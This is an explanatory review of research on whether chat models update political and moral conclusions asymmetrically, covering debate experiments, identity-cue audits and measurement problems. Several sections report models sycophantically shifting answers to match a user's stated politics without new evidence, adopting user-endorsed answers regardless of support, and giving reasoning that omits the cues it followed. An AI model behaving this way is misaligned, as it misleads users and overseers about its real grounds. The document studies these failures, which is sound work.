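# Directional asymmetry in how language models update political and moral conclusions

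## What it means for a model to update more readily in one direction

When a user disputes or corrects the answer that a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude gives to a political or moral question, the model may change its conclusion. The model shows directional asymmetry if these changes are larger or more frequent when they favour one ideological side, even though the messages that prompt them are otherwise comparable. For example, a correction that helps the progressive side of a dispute might usually change the model's conclusion, while an equally good correction that helps the conservative side usually does not. The reverse pattern would also be directional asymmetry.

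The question concerns factual corrections, in which a user points out that a factual claim behind the model's conclusion is wrong and supplies the right one. This is narrower than political bias in general. A model's baseline stance is the position it gives before anyone challenges it, and an update is the change from that stance to the one it gives afterwards. Saying that a model believes or accepts something means only that its answers assert it.

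### A fact, a value and a conclusion

In an invented case, a city sends extra police patrols to the few streets with the most shootings, and a user asks a model whether the city should continue. The model favours the patrols on the mistaken premise that a study found they cut deaths. The user then pastes in the study's results table, which shows that deaths rose. In the mirror version, the model opposes the patrols on the premise that the study found a rise in deaths, and the table shows that deaths fell. Because the case is invented, a tester can give the model either mistaken premise at the start.

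In US politics, support for heavier policing usually counts as the conservative position, so the correction showing a rise in deaths pushes in the progressive direction and the correction showing a fall pushes in the conservative direction. Two test items that differ only in this direction form a mirrored pair.

A table of deaths cannot settle what the city should do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume is famous for this point, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)* gives as the view that nobody can simply deduce statements of moral obligation from statements of fact. To get from a death count to a recommendation, the model also needs a value premise, and in the policing case that premise is to judge the policy by lives saved. The reasoning then runs as follows:

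- Value premise: the city should keep the patrols if they save lives and end them if they cost lives.
- Factual premise: the patrols cut deaths.
- Conclusion: the city should keep the patrols.

Correcting the fact reverses the conclusion, and the same is true in the mirror version. If the two tables are equally reliable and the changes in deaths are equally large, someone who judges only by lives saved has no reason to update more in one version than in the other.

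Without an agreed value premise, that inference fails. A person who opposes the patrols because officers stop many innocent residents can accept that deaths fell and still reasonably oppose them. Philosophers have long argued about how many real disputes are like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that moral disputes frequently stem from disagreement about non-moral facts, such as the effects of the death penalty. It calls a disagreement "radical" only if it would persist even in ideal circumstances, with the evidence in and everybody reasoning well. Better statistics would do little to resolve a disagreement of that kind. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich proposed as an example a "culture of honor" in the American South that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They tentatively claimed that it would be unreasonable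 to attribute the difference from the North to ignorance of non-moral facts.

### Accepting the fact and moving the conclusion

A correction can fail at two points. The first is acceptance, the model's agreement that the corrected fact is true. A model that doubts that the user's table is genuine has not accepted the correction. The second is pass-through, which is how far the model's conclusion moves once it has accepted the fact. If a model agrees that deaths rose but would still keep the patrols, its pass-through is zero.

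Two models can give the same final answers but update asymmetrically for different reasons. Suppose both change their conclusion after every progressive-direction correction but after only half of the conservative-direction ones. The first model disputes half of the conservative-direction corrections and reasons properly from the rest. The second accepts all of them but, half the time, finds a new reason to keep its old conclusion. The first model's fault is in how it weighs evidence, while the second's is in how it draws conclusions from evidence it has already accepted, so more or better evidence would not help the second model.

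Political scientists have documented this gap in people. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments, run over 11 years, that gave Americans the true size of the immigrant population. Respondents lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports a similar result for fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims about crime and jobs in the 2016 campaign. Even his supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs, but the fact-checks had no measurable effect on what they thought of him. The paper also describes how people might accept a fact without changing their view. A conservative who accepts that violent crime has fallen, for example, may credit tougher policing and longer sentences.

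The effect of a correction also depends on which fact is corrected. Thorson and Abdelaaty (2022), in *Misperceptions about Refugee Policy*, surveyed 2,565 Americans and corrected some of them on how refugee admission works, such as background checks and who qualifies. Their support for refugees rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, with similar increases among Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Others received corrections about outcomes, such as the share of refugees who depend on welfare. Their knowledge improved, but their attitudes did not change. A death count is also an outcome, so the policing case involves the type of correction that did not change attitudes in that survey.

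Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) offer suggestive evidence of one way this happens. After US respondents saw accurate information about welfare use by Mexican immigrants, they accepted the new fact and changed a value premise to fit it, namely their beliefs about which characteristics make an immigrant acceptable.

Whether language models do any of this is a separate empirical question, complicated especially in their case by the possibility that a stated reason is a result of the conclusion it appears to support. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that people's misperceptions about immigrants may result from their attitudes rather than cause them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, raise a similar worry about models, whose explanations may be rationalisations fitted to a verdict. If the model in the policing case cited the study only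 because it already favoured the patrols, its conclusion did not depend on the study and will stay the same when the study is removed.

The closest parallel in research on models is *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026). The study put models through debates of up to five turns with users of differing politics. At each turn it recorded whether the model endorsed the user's argument and, separately, the model's position on the proposition, so a model could accept the argument without changing sides. However, the study measured acceptance of an argument, which is a looser standard than agreement that a number is right.

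### What directional asymmetry is not

Directional asymmetry in updating is most often confused with a one-sided baseline stance. Audits mostly place chat models left of centre, but a model's starting position does not reveal how it will respond to new evidence. A left-leaning model could move equally far for good corrections in either direction, and a model with no lean could still move further in one. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gives some support for this distinction. It describes experiments that apply the same influence to a moral choice first one way and then the other. In roughly 40% of the conditions where models had shown no preference beforehand, they still moved significantly more in one direction. The influences were not factual corrections and the directions were not party positions, so the result shows only that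 directional asymmetry can occur without a baseline preference.

Adaptation to the user's identity is a separate case, because an identity cue indicates who is asking but provides no evidence. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) opened survey questions with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or with the same words from a progressive Democrat. Six models moved much further for the Republican. This asymmetry is large, but the models had been given no new facts. In the policing case, the equivalent would be a user who announces her party and never produces the table. The two can be hard to separate in real conversations, since a user who adds that the liberal media buried these figures has supplied a correction and an identity cue in one message.

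Sycophancy means changing an answer to suit the user without a reason that bears on the question. A common explanation is preference tuning, in which developers train a model on human or automated judgements of which answers are better. Törnberg and Schimmel note that human evaluators tend to prefer agreement, so this training may reward it. A purely sycophantic model would give way to a bare "you're wrong" from either side at the same rate, and so would show no directional asymmetry. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports something close to this on moral questions, where nine models followed social cues at similar rates whether the cue pointed toward the benchmark's answer or away from it. "Direction" in that work refers to the benchmark's answer, not to left and right.

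Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five ways of measuring it and warned that tests using invented user personas may confuse it with ordinary personalisation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a more useful definition here. They judge an update by the support the model had for it at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, a model is warranted in changing its answer when the user shows it the results table, but not when the user only says "you're wrong", even if the user is right both times. *BASIL* (2025) tries to make the same distinction by comparing a model's change of belief with the change that probability theory would require.

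A model can update evenly in both directions and still update badly. One that never updates has no directional asymmetry, but it would be a poor source of advice on policing because it would ignore good corrections along with bad ones. Shapira and colleagues tested models on factual multiple-choice questions with no political content, half of which the models had at first answered wrongly. When a user endorsed a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the different answer came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was firmer, but it also ignored most of the good corrections.

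### Recording a stance

Researchers measure an update by comparing a model's stance before and after an attempt to change it, and they have three main ways to determine that stance.

With forced choice, the model must pick an option, such as keeping the patrols or ending them. The answers are easy to score, but this method misses a shift from firm to lukewarm support. An agreement scale detects some of these shifts. Many studies use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A third method lets the model write freely, as it would for an ordinary user, and has people or another model grade the text. Elbouanani and colleagues used a panel of language models that voted on each response. On a sample of 100 responses, the panel's stance labels closely matched human ones (an F1 score of 91.2 out of 100).

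The way a question is asked can change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and asked for the judgement in different formats. Formats that all required a label agreed with one another 67.6% of the time. When free-form advice was included as well, the verdict was the same under all three formats in 35.7% of cases. The models also gave different verdicts on 4–13% of dilemmas when the researchers repeated an identical question. If a model changes its view of the patrols in one conversation in ten, the change may therefore be noise. To find out, the tester needs to ask the question several times without any correction.

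### Coding left and right

Researchers must also decide which political direction each conclusion favors. One way is to use a questionnaire's scoring key. Elbouanani and colleagues count an answer as progressive if the Political Compass Test scores it toward the economic or social left, and as conservative if it scores the other way. But the test's items are not balanced. Törnberg and Schimmel coded them by hand and found 36 that lean right as worded, 20 that lean left and six with no political content. A tendency to agree with statements therefore shifts a respondent's score to the right, by about 0.26 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

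The alternative is to compare a model with voters. For 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, Törnberg and Schimmel calculated whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning respondents. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, reflects how much of one set of answers would have to shift, and how far, to match the other. This method ties "left" and "right" to people's beliefs, but only to those of Americans between 2017 and 2021, when Pew ran the surveys.

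Törnberg and Schimmel list the US frame among their limitations. In a country where the main centre-left party campaigns for more patrols, the two versions of the policing case would swap labels even though the evidence in them stayed the same. A single left-right scale also combines economic and social views that people can hold separately. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) treats the two axes separately, but the models still tended to link them. When prompts steered the models toward different positions, few ended up economically left and socially traditional, or the reverse. Many moral dilemmas aren't associated with any party, so researchers have to justify calling one conclusion "progressive" and another "conservative".

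### What the existing experiments vary

Most of the evidence on political asymmetry concerns arguments and identities. Elbouanani and colleagues varied arguments and the politics of the people making them, while Törnberg and Schimmel varied only who was asking. No published study appears to have tested models on true factual corrections that differ only in political direction.

A few experiments come close to testing this. In one part of *SWAY* (2026), a model received genuine evidence for or against propositions drawn from a set of 100 debate questions, such as whether the United States should continue fracking. Its agreement rose with supporting evidence and fell with opposing evidence, as it should. But the experiment compared evidence for and against each proposition, not evidence that helps progressives with evidence that helps conservatives. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs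 of Language Models* (2025), one model tries to change another's answer to a moral problem, with instructions to rely on either information or values. This is close to the split between factual and value premises, but a persuader told to use information can bring up any fact and need not correct the one on which the conclusion rested.

The gap matters because an argument usually includes a value premise. Elbouanani and colleagues give the example of two users who both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it expands the state. If a model updates on the first argument but not the second, it may simply give more weight to workers' interests than to limiting government. The user with the results table doesn't need the model to accept another value, because it has already agreed to judge the patrols by lives saved.

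## The view that models yield more readily to progressive arguments

The best evidence that chat models yield more readily to progressive arguments comes from debates that Elbouanani and colleagues ran between models and users with different political views. The models endorsed arguments for progressive positions far more often than arguments for conservative ones. They also agreed with left-leaning users more often than with right-leaning users who defended the same position.

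After the model gave its baseline stance on a proposition, one or two users argued with it for up to five turns. The panel of judge models labelled each reply as challenging, qualifying, accepting or amplifying the user's argument. Accepting or amplifying counts as adoption. Conversion is stricter, because the model must start on the opposite side from the user and finish on the user's side. The study tested four open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3-70B and three from Alibaba's Qwen series.

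### Real debaters and simulated ones

The first set of debates came from Debate.org, a website where two people argued opposite sides of a question and readers voted on who had won. The researchers took 5,376 debates about politics and economics and replaced one participant in each with a model. They gave the model the other participant's first message word for word and edited later messages only enough to address the model. They placed each debater on the political spectrum using the ideology in their profile and their answers to 48 questions about political issues.

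They then ran about 150,000 debates with simulated users, played by the same four models, on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. Every simulated user had a level of expertise, a rhetorical style and one of five political profiles, which described values instead of giving party labels. The right-wing profile, for example, included property rights, personal responsibility, family and scepticism of central planning. In the version called Persona mode, the user defended whichever side followed from its profile.

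In both settings, the models had adopted left-wing users' arguments much more often by the fifth turn:

| User's politics | Adoption, Debate.org | Adoption, Persona mode |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 37.3% | 70.9% |
| Left | 39.0% | 81.9% |
| Centre | 28.1% | 63.8% |
| Right | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Radical right | 3.3% | 18.6% |

The Debate.org column is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 362 of the rebuilt conversations lasted five turns and radical-right debaters made up just 2.7% of the sample. If their share was the same in the longest conversations, the 3.3% figure is based on about ten conversations. Across Debate.org conversations of all lengths, the gap between left and right was 7.6 percentage points after adjusting for expertise, rhetoric and the distance between the model's baseline stance and the user's. The adjusted gap in Persona mode was 36.5 points.

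### Holding the position fixed

In persona mode, a left-wing user usually defends the progressive side, which the model may already favor, so the effect of the user's politics is mixed with the effect of the side being defended. Argument mode separates the two by making every type of user defend both sides. For each proposition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the study did not test, wrote three arguments for and three against from each of the five political outlooks. The simulated user could rephrase its three arguments but not add a fourth. One proposition is that a company's only social responsibility is to deliver profits to its shareholders. A radical-left user might oppose it by arguing that companies exploit workers, while a radical-right user might argue that global business weakens national industry.

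Adoption at the fifth turn depended on both the position and the user:

| User's politics | Progressive position | Conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right | 45.9% | 10.8% |
| All users | 68.4% | 26.7% |

Left-wing users did better than radical-right ones even when both defended the conservative position, where the radical right should have had its most natural arguments. The adjusted difference between left and ordinary right users was 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 15.7). That is well under half of the gap in Persona mode, so most of that gap came from which side the users had taken. The remaining difference was still larger than the effect of expertise, a 9.1-point gap between users who wrote like specialists and those who wrote like casual social-media commenters.

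Sycophancy toward the current speaker cannot fully explain the model's preference for the left, because the preference persisted when an opponent joined the conversation. The researchers found this both in 5,097 Debate.org debates, where the model read both participants' original messages, and in 14,880 simulated debates, where they balanced who spoke first. In the Debate.org debates, the model preferred the left-wing participant in 61.3% of eligible comparisons and the right-wing participant in 32.7%.

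These users gave the models very little to check. The instructions told low-expertise users to leave out statistics and experts not to invent any, and each prepared argument was a single sentence giving a reason. The 13.6-point difference shows that models respond more to some political reasoning than to other reasoning for the same conclusion, but not how they would treat a table of results from a left-wing or right-wing user.

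### Endorsing an argument without moving

A model can adopt an argument without changing its view. For example, a model that already opposes the idea that companies owe society only profits can endorse a user's argument against it on the first turn. After one message, the models had adopted 40.3% of arguments for progressive positions and 7.3% of arguments for conservative ones, so 33 points of the final 41.7-point gap were already present. Over the next four turns, adoption rose by 28.1 points for progressive positions and 19.4 points for conservative ones.

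The study's most direct evidence of directional asymmetry comes from conversion, which is closer to measuring an update because it counts only models that began on the side opposite the user's. In Argument mode, these models were 23.7 percentage points more likely to change sides when the user pushed them toward the progressive position (95% confidence interval 17.0 to 30.4).

However, the two directions involve different propositions, because a model that starts on the progressive side of a proposition can convert only to the conservative side, and vice versa. Left-leaning models start on the conservative side of relatively few propositions, and those may be unusual. A model might agree with a conservative-scored statement because it sounds like common sense, then drop it at the first objection. The researchers adjusted for how far apart the model and user began, though only on a four-label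 scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and for whether the user agreed or disagreed with the proposition as worded. They did not adjust for how easy each proposition is to abandon, so the 23.7 points could partly reflect weakly held stances.

The comparison between users avoids this problem because left and right users pushed the same models toward the same positions on the same propositions. Left users were 9.4 points more likely to convert the models. The study's evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that the reasoning behind a position matters than for the claim that models move more easily toward progressive positions.

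### Were the arguments equally good?

If GPT-5.6 Sol writes better arguments for the left, the models may have been responding to the quality of the arguments. Elbouanani and colleagues asked human annotators to check whether the arguments were of comparable quality, but they report only how often the annotators recognised the intended outlook (92% of cases) and position (96%). They also found that adjusting for message length barely changed the gap.

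There is some reason to worry that a model used to generate arguments will argue more effectively for one side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people in the UK talk about feminism. Most of them spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough, or gave it no stance. People moved toward the stance the model maintained, but they moved further when that stance was pro-feminist. They also moved in the pro-feminist direction when the model had no assigned stance. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that a model argues more effectively for positions near its own baseline. The participants may also have been more willing to move in the pro-feminist direction.

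*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports contrary evidence from an experiment in which a model judge compared arguments that four models had written for and against their own prior beliefs. The models were more persuasive when they agreed with what they were arguing, but the judge rated the arguments that contradicted the models' beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A model that leans progressive therefore does not necessarily write better progressive arguments.

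People wrote the arguments in the Debate.org experiment, so the result does not depend on a model generating them. Right-leaning debaters may have argued worse, but the site's readers did not penalise them nearly as heavily as the models did. The readers' chosen winners were spread much more evenly across the political spectrum, and the model agreed with the readers' choice in only 56.9% of cases. The readers had political views too, so their votes are an imperfect measure of argument quality.

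Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, matched arguments more tightly. For each of 450 policy dilemmas, GPT-4.1 wrote a short event containing evidence for both sides. It then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion, each limited to the evidence in that event. Both sides therefore have the same facts, although one opinion may still be better argued. The paper mainly compares stated opinions with identity cues.

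Left and right positions are harder to match for extremity than for quality. In Elbouanani and colleagues' study, the radical-left profile includes communism and anarchism, while the radical-right profile includes ethnonationalism and authoritarian rule. In Argument mode, radical-left users scored 2.6 points above centrists, and radical-right users scored 22.0 points below them. The study does not establish that the two profiles are equally far from the centre, so comparing ordinary left and right users is fairer.

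Even that comparison varies with the questions. The researchers repeated Argument mode with Qwen3-32B on 50 contemporary policy propositions. Left users' arguments were adopted 35.0% of the time, compared with 19.2% for right users and 19.0% for centrists. The left had an advantage, but the ordinary right did about as well as the centre.

### Judges with the same lean

Language models also did the scoring, and three of the four judges came from the same Qwen and Llama families as the models under test. A judge with a progressive lean might call a reply full acceptance when the user is left-wing and qualified agreement when the user is right-wing. The researchers took a majority vote and never let a model judge its own replies. The panel's adoption labels had an F1 score of 93.5 out of 100 against human labels on 100 replies.

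That score implies that roughly six or seven labels in a hundred were wrong. That is too few to create the 41.7-point gap between progressive and conservative positions. It could account for much of the 13.6-point gap between left and right users, but only if nearly all the errors favoured the left. The study does not report the human check separately for left and right users, so it is unclear whether they did.

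Bias in the judges can remain even when each answer is compared with a baseline. Fu and colleagues assume that any bias in their three judges stays about the same across conditions and so cancels out when they calculate a shift. It would not cancel out if the judges read leftward movement more generously than rightward movement. The judges agreed closely on where models stood at baseline (rank correlations of at least 0.91), but less closely on how far models moved when a user gave both an identity and an opinion (0.38 to 0.76).

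### Loaded words and premises

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found a similar imbalance in a study that involved no debates. They asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and varied the political slant of the questions. Some questions differed in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others contained opposing premises, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that they depress wages. They compared the responses with the models' answers to questions from national election surveys.

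Questions slanted toward what the study calls the "pro" side moved answers 0.74 points in that direction on a five-point scale, while those slanted toward the "anti" side moved them only 0.23 points the other way. These averages cover nine models and combine the terminology and premise experiments.

The study's "pro" side is usually the progressive one, although the study never formally equates the two. Describing the user as liberal moved every model with enough usable answers toward the pro side, and describing the user as conservative moved all of them toward the anti side. The immigration examples also fit this pattern. But the pro side on Ukraine favours British military aid, which both Labour and the Conservatives have supported. The averages therefore mostly measure movement in a progressive direction, but they include some topics that do not fit that description.

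Macmillan-Scott and colleagues describe the asymmetry but do not claim to know its cause. The size of the asymmetry also depends heavily on the baseline, which came from survey questions that were not neutral versions of the slanted ones and often asked about a different aspect of the topic. If neutral versions put the baseline about a quarter of a point closer to the pro side, the two shifts would be equal, at roughly 0.49 points each.

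The premise experiment comes close to testing factual acceptance. When the seven open-weight models rated the premises as statements, their agreement averaged 4.29 out of 5 for pro-side claims and 2.47 for anti-side claims. However, the researchers did not match the claims for accuracy, so a model that judged each one purely on the evidence could also have produced a gap.

### Evidence from other models

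Elbouanani and colleagues found the same broad ordering in all four of their models, but they did not test proprietary systems because of the cost. The effect is unlikely to be the same size in those systems, since even two models from the same company, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, differed almost fourfold in how often they adopted a user's answer in Shapira and colleagues' tests. The ordering may also differ, because Elbouanani and colleagues largely erased or reversed it by fine-tuning Qwen models on text from a different encyclopedia.

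No independent team appears to have repeated Argument mode. In the closest study to a replication, *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models including GPT-4o, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B debated moral questions with assigned personas. Libertarian-left personas persuaded most effectively, and authoritarian-right personas did poorly. But authoritarian personas on the left also had longer debates and reached agreement less often, so authoritarianism may explain part of the difference. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models playing neutral participants gave scores closer to those of Democratic participants than Republican ones. That could reflect the neutral models' baseline stance as easily as persuasion.

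Macmillan-Scott and colleagues included three proprietary models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. None is its developer's most capable model. All three moved in the direction of the slant, but changing the terminology reversed which side they supported in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for the open-weight models.

The same study also added short user biographies as identity cues. Compared with a user described as ideologically neutral, a liberal user moved Claude Haiku 5.5 by 0.46 points and a conservative user moved it by 0.16. For GPT-6 Luna, the shifts were 0.51 and 0.17. Six of the eight models in this analysis moved further for the liberal user. Haiku's figures are less certain because it refused to answer more often when the user was conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel, also using identity cues, found the opposite.

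## The view that models move further for conservative users

Telling a chat model that the user is a conservative Republican changes its political answers far more than telling it that the user is a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel reported this in May 2026, based on 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The users in this experiment gave only an identity cue, without arguments or facts, so the result may not contradict the debates in which models favoured progressive arguments.

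The researchers first gave each model three questionnaires with no introduction: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political groups, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They then repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 panel questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, this time with a sentence about the asker in front. The questions and answer options stayed the same.

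Without a cue, the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic-leaning respondents on 70–77% of the 500 questions, depending on the model. The progressive-Democrat cue raised this share to 85–93%, and the conservative-Republican cue cut it to 14–43%. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved from the left half of the scale to the right half, while the sixth, GPT-4o, moved right but stayed left of centre.

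When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, which has no partisan content, no model's share changed by more than five points. Subtler partisan cues produced a weaker version of the same asymmetry. The models moved more when the asker said they were a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation than when they said they were one at the progressive Center for American Progress.

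### How large the asymmetry is

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was 8.0 times as large as the leftward one. For each question, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answer and the answers of each party's supporters, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the Republican cue moved models 0.081 closer to Republican respondents, while the Democratic cue moved them 0.010 closer to Democratic respondents.

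The direction of this difference is much more certain than its size. All six models moved further for the Republican, even when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' answers. But the ratio depends on the calculation. Measured by distance from Democratic respondents, the shifts were 0.147 for the Republican and 0.011 for the Democrat, or about 13 to one. When the researchers averaged four runs of the experiment, the leftward shift on that measure fell to 0.000, which leaves no meaningful ratio. Counting questions gives a smaller asymmetry. The Democratic cue changed the share by 10–17 points and the Republican cue by 28–62, a ratio of about three to one between the midpoints.

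The distance measure can also fail to count leftward movement as accommodation. Suppose a question has four answers, ordered from most progressive to most conservative. Among Democrats, 30% choose the first and 70% the second, while among Republicans 70% choose the third and 30% the fourth. A model that starts on the second answer and moves one step right ends up 0.33 closer to Republicans. If it moves one step left, it ends up 0.13 further from Democrats, because it is now more progressive than most of them. The measure therefore counts only the rightward move as accommodation, although both moves are the same length. Questions like this could account for part of the eightfold ratio, separately from any adjustment for how much room the models had to move.

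### The asker that models infer

Törnberg and Schimmel explain the asymmetry by arguing that a model given a bare questionnaire infers that the person asking wants a Democrat-coded answer, meaning the option that Democrats favour most relative to Republicans. On this account, a progressive cue adds little to what the model has already inferred, whereas a conservative cue overturns it.

To test this, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear, then asked for the models' own answers. This probe used the 30 most partisan panel questions. The table compares its results with the models' answers to all 500.

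| Asker's stated identity | Answers closer to Democrats | Model expects asker to want Democrat-coded option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

In a separate probe, the models described who was probably asking. In 94% of 353 descriptions, they said it was a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, usually citing the multiple-choice format as evidence.

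The researchers treat these answers as evidence of how models read the prompt, not of the computation behind the answers, because models' reports about themselves can be inaccurate. The 75% figure may also arise because a model that considers the Democrat-coded option correct assumes that any sensible person wants to hear it. In that case, the model's own lean would produce its guess about the asker, rather than the guess producing the lean.

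A smaller result from the study also fits the inferred-asker account poorly. When the models rated the default asker's ideology from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost the midpoint. The researchers describe this as slightly left of centre, but it is hard to see why such a moderate asker would want Democrat-coded answers three-quarters of the time.

The other result comes from askers who were neither academics nor open partisans. On the 30 most partisan questions, a retiree filling in a postal survey moved the models 0.032 away from Democratic respondents, and an "ordinary American" moved them 0.035. A student doing civics homework made almost no difference. The conservative Republican moved them 0.469 on the same questions. If the models leaned left mostly to accommodate an imagined academic, the retiree should have removed much more of the lean. Perhaps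 models predict that retirees want Democrat-coded answers too, but the researchers did not include these three askers in the probe that could have shown this. They do not claim that the lean would disappear under a truly neutral prompt, and they doubt that one is easy to define.

The cue is also ambiguous, because a model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but argue that it cannot explain all of it, because models expected a Democrat-coded preference even when the prompt contained no such request. That finding concerns how models read the default prompt, so they could still treat the Republican sentence as an instruction.

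### What the correlation can show

Törnberg and Schimmel base their other main argument on a comparison of the six models. Those that leaned further left at baseline also moved further right for the Republican, with a correlation of +0.80. The researchers reason that if the left lean were a fixed ideological commitment, the models with the strongest lean should have moved least. They call the correlation a diagnostic sign of accommodation.

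Six models are too few to support that conclusion. A standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 among six cases runs from just below zero to about 0.98.

The calculation also tends to produce a positive correlation by itself. Let *B* be a model's left lean at baseline and *C* its left lean under the Republican cue. The rightward shift is *B* − *C*, so correlating the baseline with the shift means correlating *B* with *B* − *C*. If *B* and *C* are unrelated across models and vary by the same amount, the expected correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Random error adds to the effect, because a model that scores too far left at baseline by chance will seem to move further right than it really did.

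This built-in correlation is weaker when models differ more under the cue than at baseline. The question counts suggest that these models did, since they were within seven points of one another at baseline and 29 points apart under the Republican cue. With those spreads, the correlation would be only about 0.2 if the models' positions at baseline and under the cue were unrelated. However, the researchers calculated their correlation from distances, so the counts are a rough guide.

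They also report a correlation of −0.79 between baseline lean and the leftward shift under the progressive cue. This adds less support than it seems to, because the leftward shift is also calculated from the baseline, this time by subtracting it.

The +0.80 is still weak evidence against the idea that a stronger left lean makes a model harder to move right. In this small group, the models with the strongest lean were, if anything, easier to move. But it does not show why they moved. If the models simply obeyed an implied instruction to sound Republican, they would end up in similar places wherever they started, so the furthest-left ones would move furthest. The same pattern would appear if the models had been imagining a progressive asker.

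### Reasoning models that follow liberal cues

An August 2026 study by Gema, Rajani and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, seems to find the opposite asymmetry. It tested 15 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering, mainly to examine whether that reasoning mentions the user's preferences when the answer follows them. In a side analysis, 13 of the 15 models followed liberal cues more often than conservative ones. The gap reached 31 percentage points in one model, and no model favoured the conservative cue by more than one point. In seven models, the two rates were within ten points.

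Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Gema and colleagues counted how often an answer ended up on the user's side, while Törnberg and Schimmel's ratio measures how far answers moved. In the earlier experiment, answers also ended up on the liberal user's side more often. Under the progressive cue, 85–93% of answers were closer to Democrats, compared with roughly 57–86% (by subtraction) that were closer to Republicans under the conservative cue. A left-leaning model can therefore move much further for a conservative and still agree with a progressive more often.

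Gema and colleagues also handled the baseline differently, counting an answer only if the same model had not committed to a position when asked the same question without a cue. This reduces the influence of firm prior stances but doesn't guarantee a neutral starting point, because an uncommitted answer can be a refusal or a hedged reply that still leans left. If a hedged progressive reply becomes a firm one for a liberal user, they count the model as following the cue even though its position has barely moved.

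The tasks and cues also differed. Törnberg and Schimmel had models choose from a list, whereas these models wrote free text about local political disputes, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. The cues were profiles, emails, Slack messages, notes and browsing histories, which can reveal what users care about as well as which side they are on. In one example, the model's reasoning described the user as a progressive who wanted moral arguments for a town hall. Conservative profiles may have given models less detail to use, in which case the liberal advantage would partly reflect the content of the cues.

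These differences could explain the whole conflict, but no model appears in both studies, so there is no way to check whether any one model shows both patterns. Gema and colleagues had only about 100 political samples per side for each model and reported ranges instead of individual estimates.

### Separating identity from opinion

In ordinary conversation, people often reveal their politics by giving an opinion. To separate political identity from opinion, Fu and colleagues gave 13 models the same short description of a news event with an identity, an opinion, both or neither. The models then wrote a short commentary on the event. The identities were profiles of nine groups of Americans, ranging from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives".

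All 13 models shifted toward the politics of the user's identity, even when the user expressed no opinion. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted most, by up to 9.0 points toward right-leaning users and 7.0 toward left-leaning ones on a scale from −10 to +10. Although these are maximums rather than averages, they suggest a much smaller asymmetry than eight to one. The news events contained evidence for both sides, so the models may have started closer to the middle than they did on Pew's most partisan questions.

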